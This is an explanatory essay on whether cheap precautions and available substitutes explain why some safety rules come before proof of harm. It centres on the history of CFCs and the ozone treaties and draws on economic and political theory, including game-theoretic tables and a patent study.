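# Cheap precaution and available substitutes as conditions for early safety rules

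## Why would the cost of precaution decide when safety rules are made?

Most safety rules come after the harm. Countries limited exhaust fumes only after they had put millions of dirty cars on the road, an example from *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new hazards. A few are *anticipatory rules*, which are binding or generally obeyed safety rules that people adopt before the harm they target has happened or been proved. Three cases have become the standard examples.

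The chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits CFCs worldwide.

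NASA kept the crews of Apollo 11, 12 and 14 in isolation for about three weeks, in case they had brought living organisms back from the Moon. Nobody had evidence that the Moon held any, and NASA dropped the quarantine from Apollo 15 onward.

In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because a modified microbe might escape and spread disease. The work resumed under laboratory containment rules, which the US National Institutes of Health issued in 1976, and the feared outbreaks did not occur.

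One explanation for all three is that precaution was cheap. Spray cans could use other propellants, the quarantine was a small part of the Apollo budget, and the biologists gave up some months of work. If that explanation is right, early rules on artificial intelligence may be hard to get, because many people think that slowing AI development would be very expensive.

### Three versions of the claim

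The strongest version is the *necessity claim*, that anticipatory rules arise only where precaution is cheap. One clear case of a government adopting an expensive rule before anyone had proved the harm would refute it. But this test works only if someone judges the cost without considering whether the rule passed. If every rule that passed counts as cheap because people accepted it, no evidence could count against the claim.

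The *likelihood claim* is weaker. It holds that cheap precaution makes anticipatory rules more likely, so a single expensive early rule doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require showing, across many hazards that people suspected before they had proof, that hazards that were cheap to guard against got early rules no more often than expensive ones. Cheap precautions that nobody required therefore matter as much as the famous successes, but they are harder to find because historians seldom write about rules that never existed. Ozone, Moon rocks and recombinant DNA can't test the likelihood claim on their own.

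The *stringency claim* is that cost decides how strict an early rule is, even where it does not decide whether a rule is made. The evidence for or against it comes from comparing the precautions that officials adopted in each case with those they waived. If they accepted expensive measures while waiving cheap ones that would have protected people just as well, the claim is weakened.

Even if early rules consistently coincided with cheap precautions, there would be doubt about whether low cost was the cause, because other favorable conditions tend to accompany it. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to reasonable substitutes for CFCs, but also to a harm that was easy to explain (skin cancer), strong scientific agreement, and benefits that most countries calculated to be larger than the costs. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007),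 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a similar explanation for why American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half soon after the first warnings: skin cancer is easy to picture, and spray cans are not central to daily life. Because both were true at once, that episode can't show which of them caused the drop.

### What counts as cost

The *cost of precaution* is everything people give up to reduce a risk, including money, time, performance and other benefits. *Compliance cost* is the part that comes from continuing an activity in a safer way. For example, a deodorant company that changes its propellant pays for new valves but keeps selling deodorant. *Forgone benefit* is the part people lose when an activity slows down or stops. Halting an experiment requires no new equipment, but people lose the value of having the results sooner.

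This is why the argument depends so much on substitutes, which are other products or methods that do most of the same job without the hazard. With a substitute, people keep most of the benefit and pay the cost of switching, which is usually much smaller than the value of the benefit they would otherwise lose. Without one, a ban on CFC refrigerants would mean giving up refrigerators or going back to older refrigerants, which could catch fire or poison people.

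It also matters who pays, because a rule can be cheap for a country but ruinous for the one party able to block it. British exports of CFCs earned substantial foreign exchange, and the British government, on Sunstein's account, listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. European firms wanted to keep their markets and delay the expense of switching for as long as they could. Switching to a different hairspray would hardly have affected the average British household, but households had no part in the discussion.

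Finally, people act on the cost they expect, and they can be badly wrong about it. European industry warned that CFC limits would destroy tens of thousands of jobs, and those warnings weighed heavily with European governments, whether or not they were accurate. Sunstein explains US support for the ozone treaty by perceived costs and benefits, and does not endorse any particular set of figures. So cheap precaution might not be necessary for early rules, even if governments adopt them only when they believe precaution is cheap.

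### The basic sum

A simple test shows why cost should matter at all. A precaution pays when

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the precaution.

Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, and a precaution would halve that chance. The expected loss is $10 billion, the precaution removes half of it, and so it is worth up to $5 billion. At a price of $2 billion it is a bargain, and at $20 billion it is a waste. The answer also flips if the price stays put and the probability moves:

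| Chance of the disaster | Value of halving it | Worth $2 billion? | Worth $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.5 billion | No | No |
| 1% | $5 billion | Yes | No |
| 10% | $50 billion | Yes | Yes |

The break-even probability is the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. It is 4% for the $20 billion precaution, 0.4% for the $2 billion one, and 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, for one costing $50 million.

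I think the best theoretical reason to expect cheap precautions to come early is that people can accept them without agreeing on the probability of harm. People can't agree on that probability before the harm has happened. In the genetic engineering debate, some experts saw a real risk of catastrophe and others disputed it, and according to *Social Control of Technological Risks* the true probability may have been tiny or unknowable. Someone who thinks the chance of harm is 1% and someone who thinks it is 10% will disagree about a $20 billion precaution, but both can accept one that costs $50 million.

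But this calculation does not show that regulators should make early rules only when precaution is cheap. A large enough loss justifies a very large expense, and "cheap" can mean either small in absolute terms or small relative to the harm. The case for the ozone treaty relied mostly on the relative sense. White House economists found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even using industry's own cost estimate. James Hammitt, whose study of the decision Sunstein cites, judged that a comparison without numbers would have been enough.

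An expected-cost calculation counts a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion, which few people would accept if the larger loss included their own country. It also leaves out the hazards that precautions create, unless someone remembers to count them as costs. Manufacturers first put CFCs in refrigerators as the safe option, for example, and CFCs turned out to damage the ozone layer.

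### Why politics departs from the sum

The people who bear a policy's costs are usually not the people who benefit, and the two groups have different amounts of influence, so governments don't simply add up costs and benefits. The American political scientist James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation on this observation. As Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, the politics of a policy depends on whether its costs and its benefits each fall on a narrow group or are spread thinly over many people. This gives four kinds of politics, and Stanford's teaching handout *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* lists their usual names.

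| Who pays | Who gains | Name | What Wilson expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest group politics | Two organised sides bargain, and keep reopening the bargain |
| Many, a little each | A few | Client politics | The winners secure their advantage and avoid publicity |
| A few | Many, a little each | Entrepreneurial politics | Legislators build a public campaign against an identifiable evil |
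| Many, a little each | Many, a little each | Majoritarian politics | Little organised conflict |

Most safety rules belong in the third row. Melnick, a political scientist, gives the usual reasoning with the example of clean air. Each citizen gains a small amount and has little reason to organise, while the costs fall heavily on a fairly small number of companies. Anticipatory rules face a harder version of this problem, because nobody has fallen ill yet and the people the rule would save don't know who they are. The benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and concrete, and they go to particular people.

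Political pressure can also distort officials' estimates of the probability of harm. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can withstand. They argue that pressure to fish leads officials to resolve this uncertainty optimistically, so overfishing happens even under laws meant to prevent it. Officials can therefore reject a precaution that an unbiased estimate of the risk would justify.

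Wilson thought organised business could lose. In the 1960s Congress passed automobile safety laws over the objections of well-organised companies, and he used this as part of his case against rival theories. He thought important new policies needed a shift in public opinion, which might come from a dramatic event, exceptional leadership, new political elites or ideas that slowly accumulated through the media. An anticipatory rule is made before the disaster, so it lacks the most obvious of these causes. A frightening image can sometimes take the disaster's place, and the loss of the planet's "protective shield" probably did. Wilson also expected such campaigns to shape the rule as much as analysis did, because legislators who are denouncing an evil gain little by compromising with it. Politics can therefore produce rules stricter than the balance of costs and benefits would justify, or no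 rules at all.

On this account, low cost matters because it reduces opposition to a rule. A cost of $2 billion spread over a hundred million shoppers is $20 each, which is too little for a shopper to lobby over. If two chemical companies bear the same $2 billion, they have good reason to spend heavily on lobbying. The likelihood claim therefore needs a measure of the cost to organised payers, and the national total can be a poor guide to that.

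Gustavsson found a weakness in Wilson's scheme, because the costs depend on the starting point. If a country already taxes high earners heavily, a small cut in their rate seems to benefit a few people at the expense of many. Compared with having no income tax at all, the same system still benefits many people at the expense of a few. The starting point also mattered in the ozone negotiations. When the United States began pressing other countries to ban CFC propellants in 1983, it had already banned them at home five years earlier, so the proposal cost Americans almost nothing, but it was a new expense for Britain.

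Wilson's scheme also suggests why scientific research might be a special case. Laboratories depend on public money, and funders can attach conditions to it. Researchers in a new field are few and tend to know each other. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives these as reasons why societies have found risks from research easier to control than many risks from industry. These reasons concern control rather than cost, so if they made the early genetic engineering rules possible, the low cost of those rules may have been incidental.

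### Two countries

Safety rules between countries are also harder to make because a sovereign state cannot be outvoted. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, stresses that no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states, so a treaty has to give each member a reason to stay in.

In this example, two identical countries face a shared hazard. If a country takes precautions, it pays 3 and both countries gain a benefit. Only the size of that benefit differs between the two halves of the table. Each entry shows what one country ends up with.

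| | The other country acts | The other country does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit of 2 to each country** | | |
| This country acts | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| This country does nothing | 2 | 0 |
| **Benefit of 4 to each country** | | |
| This country acts | 4 + 4 − 3 = 5 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| This country does nothing | 4 | 0 |

With a benefit of 2, doing nothing is better for each country whatever its neighbour does (2 beats 1, and 0 beats −1). So both do nothing and get 0, although each would get 1 if both acted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. With a benefit of 4 the dilemma disappears, because acting is better for each country whatever its neighbour does.

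*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) extends the dilemma to any number of countries. The dilemma arises when a country's cost of acting exceeds its own benefit from that action. The country does not count the benefit to the rest of the world when it decides. A cheap substitute can therefore also remove the dilemma. If the benefit stays at 2 and a new product cuts the cost from 3 to 1.5, each country gains 0.5 by acting alone, so it has a reason to act even without an agreement.

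Writers differ over whether ozone was such a dilemma. Barrett's 1999 article lists protection of the ozone layer among the problems that resemble one. Sunstein denies that the Montreal Protocol presented one, because the United States and some other key countries stood to gain from making the cuts even if nobody else did, and many countries did cut early. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Barrett's models treat all countries as alike and real countries differ. Suppose each act of precaution costs 3, and one country gains 4 from each act while its neighbour gains only 2. The first country acts and the second does not. If the second also acted, it would lose 1 and the first would gain another 4, so any payment between 1 and 4 from the first to the second would leave both better off. The ozone treaty came to include payments of this kind, from rich countries to poor ones.

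Barrett also concluded that nearly all the world's countries could sustain full cooperation only where the total gains from it are small. A treaty holds together only if its members would really punish a country that quits, and in his model they do so by ceasing to cooperate themselves. When cooperation is very valuable, this would hurt the punishers too much for the threat to be believable. The model is deliberately simple, but it counts against the idea that a big enough danger will make every country cooperate.

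### The value of waiting

Besides making a rule now or making none, there is usually a third option, which is to wait and find out more. The classic treatment is Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Quasi-option value*, an OECD textbook chapter, explains their idea with a forest that could become farmland. Clearing the forest is permanent. Leaving it alone for now keeps both choices open, and in the meantime somebody may learn what the forest is worth. Economists call the value of that chance to learn quasi-option value. Including it makes clearing the forest today harder to justify than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would suggest.

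Waiting is the cautious choice in the forest example, but with safety rules the cautious choice is often to act, because waiting lets the hazard continue. The earlier precaution is worth $5 billion, so at a price of $4 billion it passes the basic test with a gain of $1 billion. But suppose the 1% combines two possibilities: a one in ten chance that the hazard is real, in which case the disaster has a 10% probability, and a nine in ten chance that there is no hazard. A year of research would show which is true. A government that waits spends nothing in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth it spends $4 billion to remove $50 billion of expected loss. Waiting is therefore worth $4.6 billion on average, compared with $1 billion from acting at once.

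That assumes that a year's delay does no damage. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, so some of the damage from a year of emissions can't be undone, which lowers the value of waiting. In the example, though, the government can't get back the $4 billion if the hazard turns out not to exist, so waiting is still the better choice unless the delay makes more than 72% of the avoidable loss unavoidable.

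Suppose the government instead pays $0.4 billion for the precaution in the first year and the other $3.6 billion only if research confirms the danger. Acting at once is then worth about $4.2 billion, and it is better than waiting if delay would make just over 7% of the avoidable loss impossible to prevent. The precaution still costs $4 billion if the hazard is real, but the government loses only $0.4 billion if it is not, and this lowers the threshold by a factor of ten.

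So a precaution's headline cost can mislead, because timing depends on how much of that cost people could recover if they changed their minds. A *moratorium*, an agreed temporary halt to an activity, looks attractive on this measure because people can lift it and its main drawback is delay. A rule that makes an industry scrap its factories looks much worse. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that irrecoverable spending often favours leniency more strongly than irreversible damage favours strictness. However, the OECD chapter reports few real measurements of the value of waiting. In one of them, a study of Costa Rican forests, the value of waiting mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right.

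Delay helps only if research can help settle the question in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks* raises a doubt about the genetic engineering pause. The assessments reassured the relevant experts, the work went ahead and nothing terrible happened. But if the experts knew too little to judge the risk, the assessments may have been mostly a formality, and the decision to proceed a gamble that happened to turn out well.

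### Control gets dearer with time

Waiting also makes a technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that attempts to steer a technology face a dilemma. Early on, people could easily change its course, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). By then, companies have built factories and customers have come to rely on the product.

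CFCs fit the pattern. In the early 1930s they were a new refrigerant with few users, and a rule against them would have cost very little, but nobody had any reason to want one. By the time Rowland and Molina warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, the chemicals were in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and military equipment, and brought in billions of dollars.

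The dilemma makes the cost explanation hard to test. The cost that counts is the cost at the moment of decision, and early rules may be cheap simply because they are early. A rule made before an industry has grown up closes few factories, while controlling the same hazard twenty years later would have been expensive. A record full of cheap early rules therefore might not show that people made them because they were cheap. The useful cases are rules made before proof of harm but after the industry had grown up. The CFC rules are one example, since they came decades into the industry's life.

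Collingridge's dilemma is a tendency, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists classes of hazard that rich countries have handled fairly well despite it. Some new technologies cause harm through pollutants that regulators already understand. In nuclear power and civil aviation, engineers build in layers of protection without knowing exactly which failures to expect, though the article notes that some of those layers may be excessively costly. It also counts the early genetic engineering rules as a success, with reservations. It lists CFCs among the difficult and contentious cases, because the way they caused harm was new to science and the products were already widespread. Artificial intelligence belongs to another difficult group, technologies so loosely defined that knowledge and control are both weak.

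Part of Collingridge's advice for people caught in the dilemma was to keep options open. Genus and Stirling explain that a society with several technical ways of doing a job does not have to rely on any one of them, so it can drop a bad one without great loss. Keeping a substitute available therefore makes later control cheaper. Arguments over whether a control is feasible also sometimes prompt engineers to show that it is, and a measure that looked extravagant early in a dispute may look moderate later. Economists call this kind of invention *induced innovation* when a rule prompts it, so a low cost can be the result of a safety rule as well as the reason for one.

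## Did cheap CFC substitutes come before the ozone rules or because of them?

CFCs are the usual example of a hazard that people could afford to remove, and chemists had identified possible substitutes long before the Montreal Protocol. Writers disagree about whether those substitutes were cheap, or even usable, when governments acted. If companies had good substitutes ready, the ozone case supports the view that governments regulate early when precaution is cheap. If companies developed them because of the rules, the low cost was partly a result of regulation, and waiting for precaution to become cheap might have delayed the rules indefinitely.

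### Why CFCs were hard to replace

In 1928 CFCs began to replace dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) explains their appeal. CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine and are unusually stable, so they don't burn or corrode metal. They also evaporate at low temperatures, which makes them efficient coolants, and they cost little to make. Manufacturers later used them to push deodorant out of spray cans, blow bubbles into foam, cool cars and clean circuit boards.

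CFCs were safe to use in kitchens because they are stable, but that stability also lets them damage the ozone layer. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light frees their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules without being used up. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, lasts about a century in the air.

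Chemists could work out what structure a CFC substitute should have. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, which lasts about 12 years and mostly breaks down in the lower atmosphere. Per kilogram, it does roughly 3% as much ozone damage as CFC-11, the standard for comparison. Replacing both chlorine atoms gives HFC-32, which does not damage ozone because it contains no chlorine. Chemists had patented members of both families, HCFCs (some chlorine) and HFCs (no chlorine), in the 1930s.

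But a company that knew the formula for a substitute still had to make the chemical cheaply in bulk, show that it would not poison anyone, and redesign compressors and other equipment to run on it. Spray cans required none of this, because a deodorant maker could switch to a pump, a roll-on or another propellant.

### From the first warning to the end of production

After the 1974 warning, DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity, helped to pay for $3–5 million of academic research and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. A spokesman estimated that industries connected with CFCs added $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed 200,000 people. The fullest account of the company's conduct is Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), *There's Money in the Air*,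 which draws on interviews with DuPont officials.

Shoppers began turning away from CFC sprays before the national ban. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would take CFCs out of its sprays, and other consumer brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon, an atmospheric chemist, says that this shift destroyed the American manufacturer's market. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and the national ban took effect in 1978. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also banned them, while Germany sought a ban across the European Community but failed to get one.

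The ban left American producers with idle factories and no power to raise prices, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. In Europe, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) and Atochem kept selling propellant.

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits on CFCs beyond sprays. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. The lobby was hardly needed, because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation, and in 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences cut its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Its chemists had found several candidates by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive.

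British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next summer two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Management accepted their advice to keep production at its existing level, and in September 1986 the company announced its support for international limits.

A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut by the end of the 1990s, far more than DuPont had endorsed. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already thinned over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont's management decided to stop making CFCs. At a 1990 meeting in London, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

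The 1978 ban is plainly an anticipatory rule. The treaty is a less clear case, because diplomats already knew about the ozone hole when they signed it, though they had no proof of what caused it. Aircraft measurements tied the loss to chlorine almost immediately after the signing.

### The easy uses went first

| Use | Alternatives | What governments and companies did |
|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Pumps, roll-ons and other propellants, available in the 1970s | US ban in 1978; most of Europe kept CFC sprays into the late 1980s |
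| Food packaging foam | HCFC-22, already in large-scale production | US packers agreed in May 1988 to drop CFC-12 within a year |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based and plant-based cleaners, announced from 1988 | Companies switched soon after the treaty |
| Refrigerators and air conditioners | New molecules and altered equipment | Treaty limits from 1987; the US ended CFC production after 1995 |
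| Fumigating soil with methyl bromide | Several partial alternatives, no full replacement | Treaty limits from 1992, with long exemptions |

Congress deliberately sorted the uses in roughly this way. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, it began with "nonessential" uses, meaning those with ready substitutes, and put off the others. This is good evidence for the stringency claim, because the chemicals were equally dangerous whichever product they leaked from, yet officials were strict where compliance cost little.

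Circuit boards are a less clear case. DuPont expected electronics companies to wait for a chemical that would work in their existing machines. The companies instead switched to water-based cleaning, or changed the process so that boards needed no cleaning, and this undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Replacing CFCs in this use had looked hard in 1986 but turned out to be fairly easy, and the companies discovered this while facing a deadline.

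Methyl bromide posed the opposite problem. Farmers inject the gas into soil before planting crops such as strawberries because it kills worms, fungi and weeds in one treatment. It also destroys ozone, and governments added it to the treaty in 1992. Rich countries were due to stop using it by 2005, but the treaty lets them request exemptions for critical uses, and California strawberry growers relied on these for about another decade. Fumigating traded goods against pests remains exempt. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, members were still receiving reports from a methyl bromide committee in November 2026, but they reduced the requirement to one report every two years.

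Cheap substitutes were not enough to produce rules, however. Spray cans accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, and European companies could have bought the same pumps and propellants as American ones, but only a handful of countries banned CFC sprays. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, thought the early bans still mattered, because they cut world CFC use by 30% for a time and showed sceptical governments that controls could work. New uses of CFCs soon offset this cut, and the European Community resisted controls for years afterwards.

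### Why a producer might want a rule

DuPont's change of position puzzled its rivals, and European producers suspected that it had made a secret breakthrough. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed its position because it stood to make more money from substitutes than from CFCs, but only if a government forced customers to switch.

By the mid-1980s CFCs were a commodity with thin margins, and large customers demanded discounts. The substitutes would be specialty chemicals, which few companies could make because they required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. DuPont expected them to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of CFCs.

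Suppose a company sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne, and each tonne costs $950 to make. It earns $5,000. If a ban moves half of those sales to a substitute that sells for $7,000 a tonne and costs $5,000 to make, the company earns $100,000. These figures are invented, but they show how a company can earn much more from a smaller market.

The customers had little reason to fight. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 of CFC and the substitute costs ten times as much, the refrigerator costs $18 more, a rise of 3%. Manufacturers worried more that a sudden change would make existing equipment useless, so they cared about the timetable.

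No producer could make this switch alone, because its customers would buy CFCs from someone else. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive." The rule also had to bind European producers such as ICI and Atochem. American producers had already lost an estimated 20% of the world market through the 1978 ban, and DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that European companies would gain no advantage from it.

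This brings the ozone treaty somewhat closer to what Wilson calls client politics, in which a few gain at the expense of many. DuPont, the most powerful company that might have lost from the treaty, expected to gain from it, and CFCs were only about 2% of its revenue. So the total cost of a precaution may matter less than whether the companies able to block it have something else to sell.

DuPont's profit motive is easy to overstate. The company wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it accepted the 50% cut partly because it feared a stricter American law. It also earned less from the transition than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs in 1990 and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to sell until cleaner chemicals replaced them. Demand for substitutes shrank as users found ways to do without them.

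### Pielke against Parson

In 2011 two American academics argued over whether this history meant that governments should regulate carbon first and trust engineers to develop the technology, or make clean energy cheap first.

In *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued that substitutes made the ozone rules possible. He pointed out that DuPont had picked HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time the Montreal Protocol was signed. In 1988 the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market." In Pielke's view, small technical advances made small policy steps easier, which encouraged more advances, and this had begun well before the protocol.

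Pielke was responding to Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations. Parson had told Grist, an American environmental magazine, that the decisive advances all came after the political decision to cut CFCs by half. He wrote that any competent chemist could have listed the candidate substitutes in 1974, and that this was the easy part. In 1979 DuPont reported that every alternative had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. All the producers stopped work on substitutes within a year or so. They resumed it, at high intensity, only when the threat of regulation returned in 1986. The breakthroughs, many of them small and for particular uses, began in early 1988.

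Parson's account doesn't fit a simple version of the cost explanation. When the EPA asked DuPont in mid-1986 what it knew about alternatives to CFCs, the company repeated its 1979 message, having learned nothing in between. In 1979, listeners had taken that message to mean that replacing CFCs was hardly possible. In 1986, with some help from environmental groups and EPA officials, they took it to mean that a few years of work and a higher price would probably be enough. The evidence about cost was the same, but people now wanted a substitute more.

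Pielke reasonably replied that if the industry started in 1986 and had workable products within three years, the problem was "technologically trivial", and ozone is an even worse guide to climate than he had said. He may be right about how hard the switch was, but nobody could be sure of that in 1987, and governments had to decide based on what they expected.

A former lobbyist for the car-parts trade, writing anonymously in the blog post *lost in ozone again* (2011), recalled that garages and carmakers knew before the treaty that substitutes existed, would cost more and would work slightly worse. This is compatible with Parson, who never denied that candidates existed, but it suggests that the industry expected an expensive nuisance rather than a catastrophe. The post's author wrote that "Had it been the ozone layer vs refrigeration, refrigeration would have won," but thought the real disagreement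 was small.

Pielke himself quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called it a chicken-and-egg situation. Without regulation there could be no substitutes, but many people also believed that "without the promise of substitutes there could be no regulation." Governments needed a credible prospect of substitutes, and in 1987 they had one, but they had actual substitutes only for sprays and a few other uses.

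### Counting the patents

If companies had developed CFC substitutes before 1987, their patents should show it. Dugoua tested this in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025). The figures below come from the June 2023 version, finished three days before the journal accepted the article.

Dugoua searched for the names of 14 HCFCs and HFCs that experts considered promising substitutes, and found them in 3,270 US patents and 1,926 articles in Elsevier journals. Counts rose sharply after 1987, but chemical research might have been growing anyway. So Dugoua compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, such as benzene and formaldehyde, that US law lists as hazardous air pollutants. The control group was the 28 pollutants whose patent or article counts had followed the most similar trend before the treaty.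 This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the control group's change from the substitutes' change to remove whatever affected both groups alike.

In a second test, Dugoua treated the 14 substitutes as a single chemical and used a method called synthetic control to compare it with a weighted blend of pollutants that matched its earlier history.

| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 |
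|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 21 per substitute (almost 400%) | 13 per substitute (576%) |
| Synthetic control | 84 in all (135%) | 49 in all (177%) |

The smaller figures are safer to use because counting by molecule counts a patent more than once if it mentions more than one substitute, as nearly four in ten do. Even by the smaller figures, patenting more than doubled.

Dugoua also tested the claim that companies had already developed substitutes in secret. Such companies would have rushed to patent their technology before competitors did once the treaty created a market, causing a sudden jump in patents in late 1987. Monthly counts instead rose gradually, and the difference from the control group became statistically significant only in 1989. DuPont and Allied, another American producer, did file some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they had a head start.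 But 87% of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of signing the treaty from the effects of later amendments and national laws, as Dugoua says, or from those of the scientific news of March 1988. Dugoua tried to rule out consumer pressure by looking at six substitutes used only in industrial settings, such as precision cleaning, and found a similar rise. But the news could also have led companies to expect stricter rules, which this check would not detect. The list of 14 molecules may also favour chemicals that companies had already begun to develop because of the treaty, since most of it comes from a December 1988 report.

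These are reasons to doubt the exact size of the effect, but they do little to show that finished substitutes were ready before the ozone rules. The patents support Parson on timing.

Barrett argues that large treaties form only where cooperation is cheap and therefore achieves little. Dugoua answers that cooperation can be cheap at first and make the next step cheaper. In 1987 companies could make large cuts at low cost by recycling CFCs, wasting less and replacing them where that was easy. Beyond that, the cost rose steeply, and nobody knew how far.

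In the earlier example, each act of precaution benefits both countries by 2. Suppose the easy half of the job costs a country 1.5 and the hard half costs 3. Each country will do the easy half even on its own, since 2 is more than 1.5, but will refuse the hard half. Now suppose a treaty covers only the easy half, but companies learn enough while complying to bring the cost of the hard half down to 1.8. Both countries will then do the hard half too, so the limited treaty has made a more ambitious one possible.

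This fits what happened, since negotiators failed to get a full ban in 1987 and got one in 1990. It isn't proof, because the scientific evidence also became much stronger in those three years, so governments had more to gain from a ban as well as less to pay. More important for the cost explanation, somebody had to act first, before anyone knew what a full ban would cost.

### What the 1970s could have done

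In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021) examined whether governments could have acted much sooner. They modelled a world that responded at once to the 1974 warning with the means available at the time. Their coauthor McFarland had done modelling in 1986 that helped change DuPont's position.

In this scenario, almost all spray cans worldwide stop using CFCs from 1975. Some foams are made entirely without CFCs, and insulating foam uses half as much. HCFC-22 takes over 20% of refrigerant use from 1980, and better servicing stops leaks. The model tracks how much chlorine and bromine, weighted by their power to destroy ozone, reaches the stratosphere.

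Peak ozone loss is about 20% lower over the middle latitudes and 30% lower over the poles. Ozone recovers about 20 years sooner in the middle latitudes, and the Antarctic hole closes about 25 years sooner. The hole still forms, because the CFCs released before anyone had warned about them were enough to cause it. Since CFCs also trap heat, the scenario avoids the warming equivalent of 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, or 16% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

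Some of the assumptions are optimistic. Recycling equipment for car air conditioners arrived in 1989, but the scenario has similar practices in place worldwide by 1978. The plant-based solvent that replaced much of the CFC used on circuit boards dates from 1988, after a year of research in anticipation of the treaty. If Parson is right, both appeared when they did because of the rules, so a government in 1975 could not have counted on them. Willi and colleagues say they don't blame the governments of the time, which faced disputed science and had no credible estimate of the costs.

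The assumption that cheap substitutes came before the rules is much safer for sprays, which made up more than half of the CFC market. Precaution on sprays was cheap in 1975, yet most countries declined to take it for over a decade. That counts against the claim that cheap precaution makes early rules more likely, unless cost means the cost to the companies able to object.

### The substitute that warmed the planet

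HFCs avoided the ozone problem because they contain no chlorine, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-134a, which carmakers adopted for air conditioning, warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. Maxwell and Briscoe noted in 1997 that some car executives were already worried about this warming. The price of a substitute can therefore leave out much of the harm it does, as the price of CFCs had.

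By 2016 world use of HFCs was growing by 10–15% a year, mainly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs and because people were buying more air conditioners. That October the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under a treaty designed to protect the ozone layer. Under the timetable in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), rich countries must cut HFCs by 85% from their baseline by 2036, and most developing countries by 80% by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries starts in 2028 and has until 2047 to reach 85%. Without the amendment, HFC emissions would have nearly tripled between 2020 and 2050. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100.

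World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified its Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

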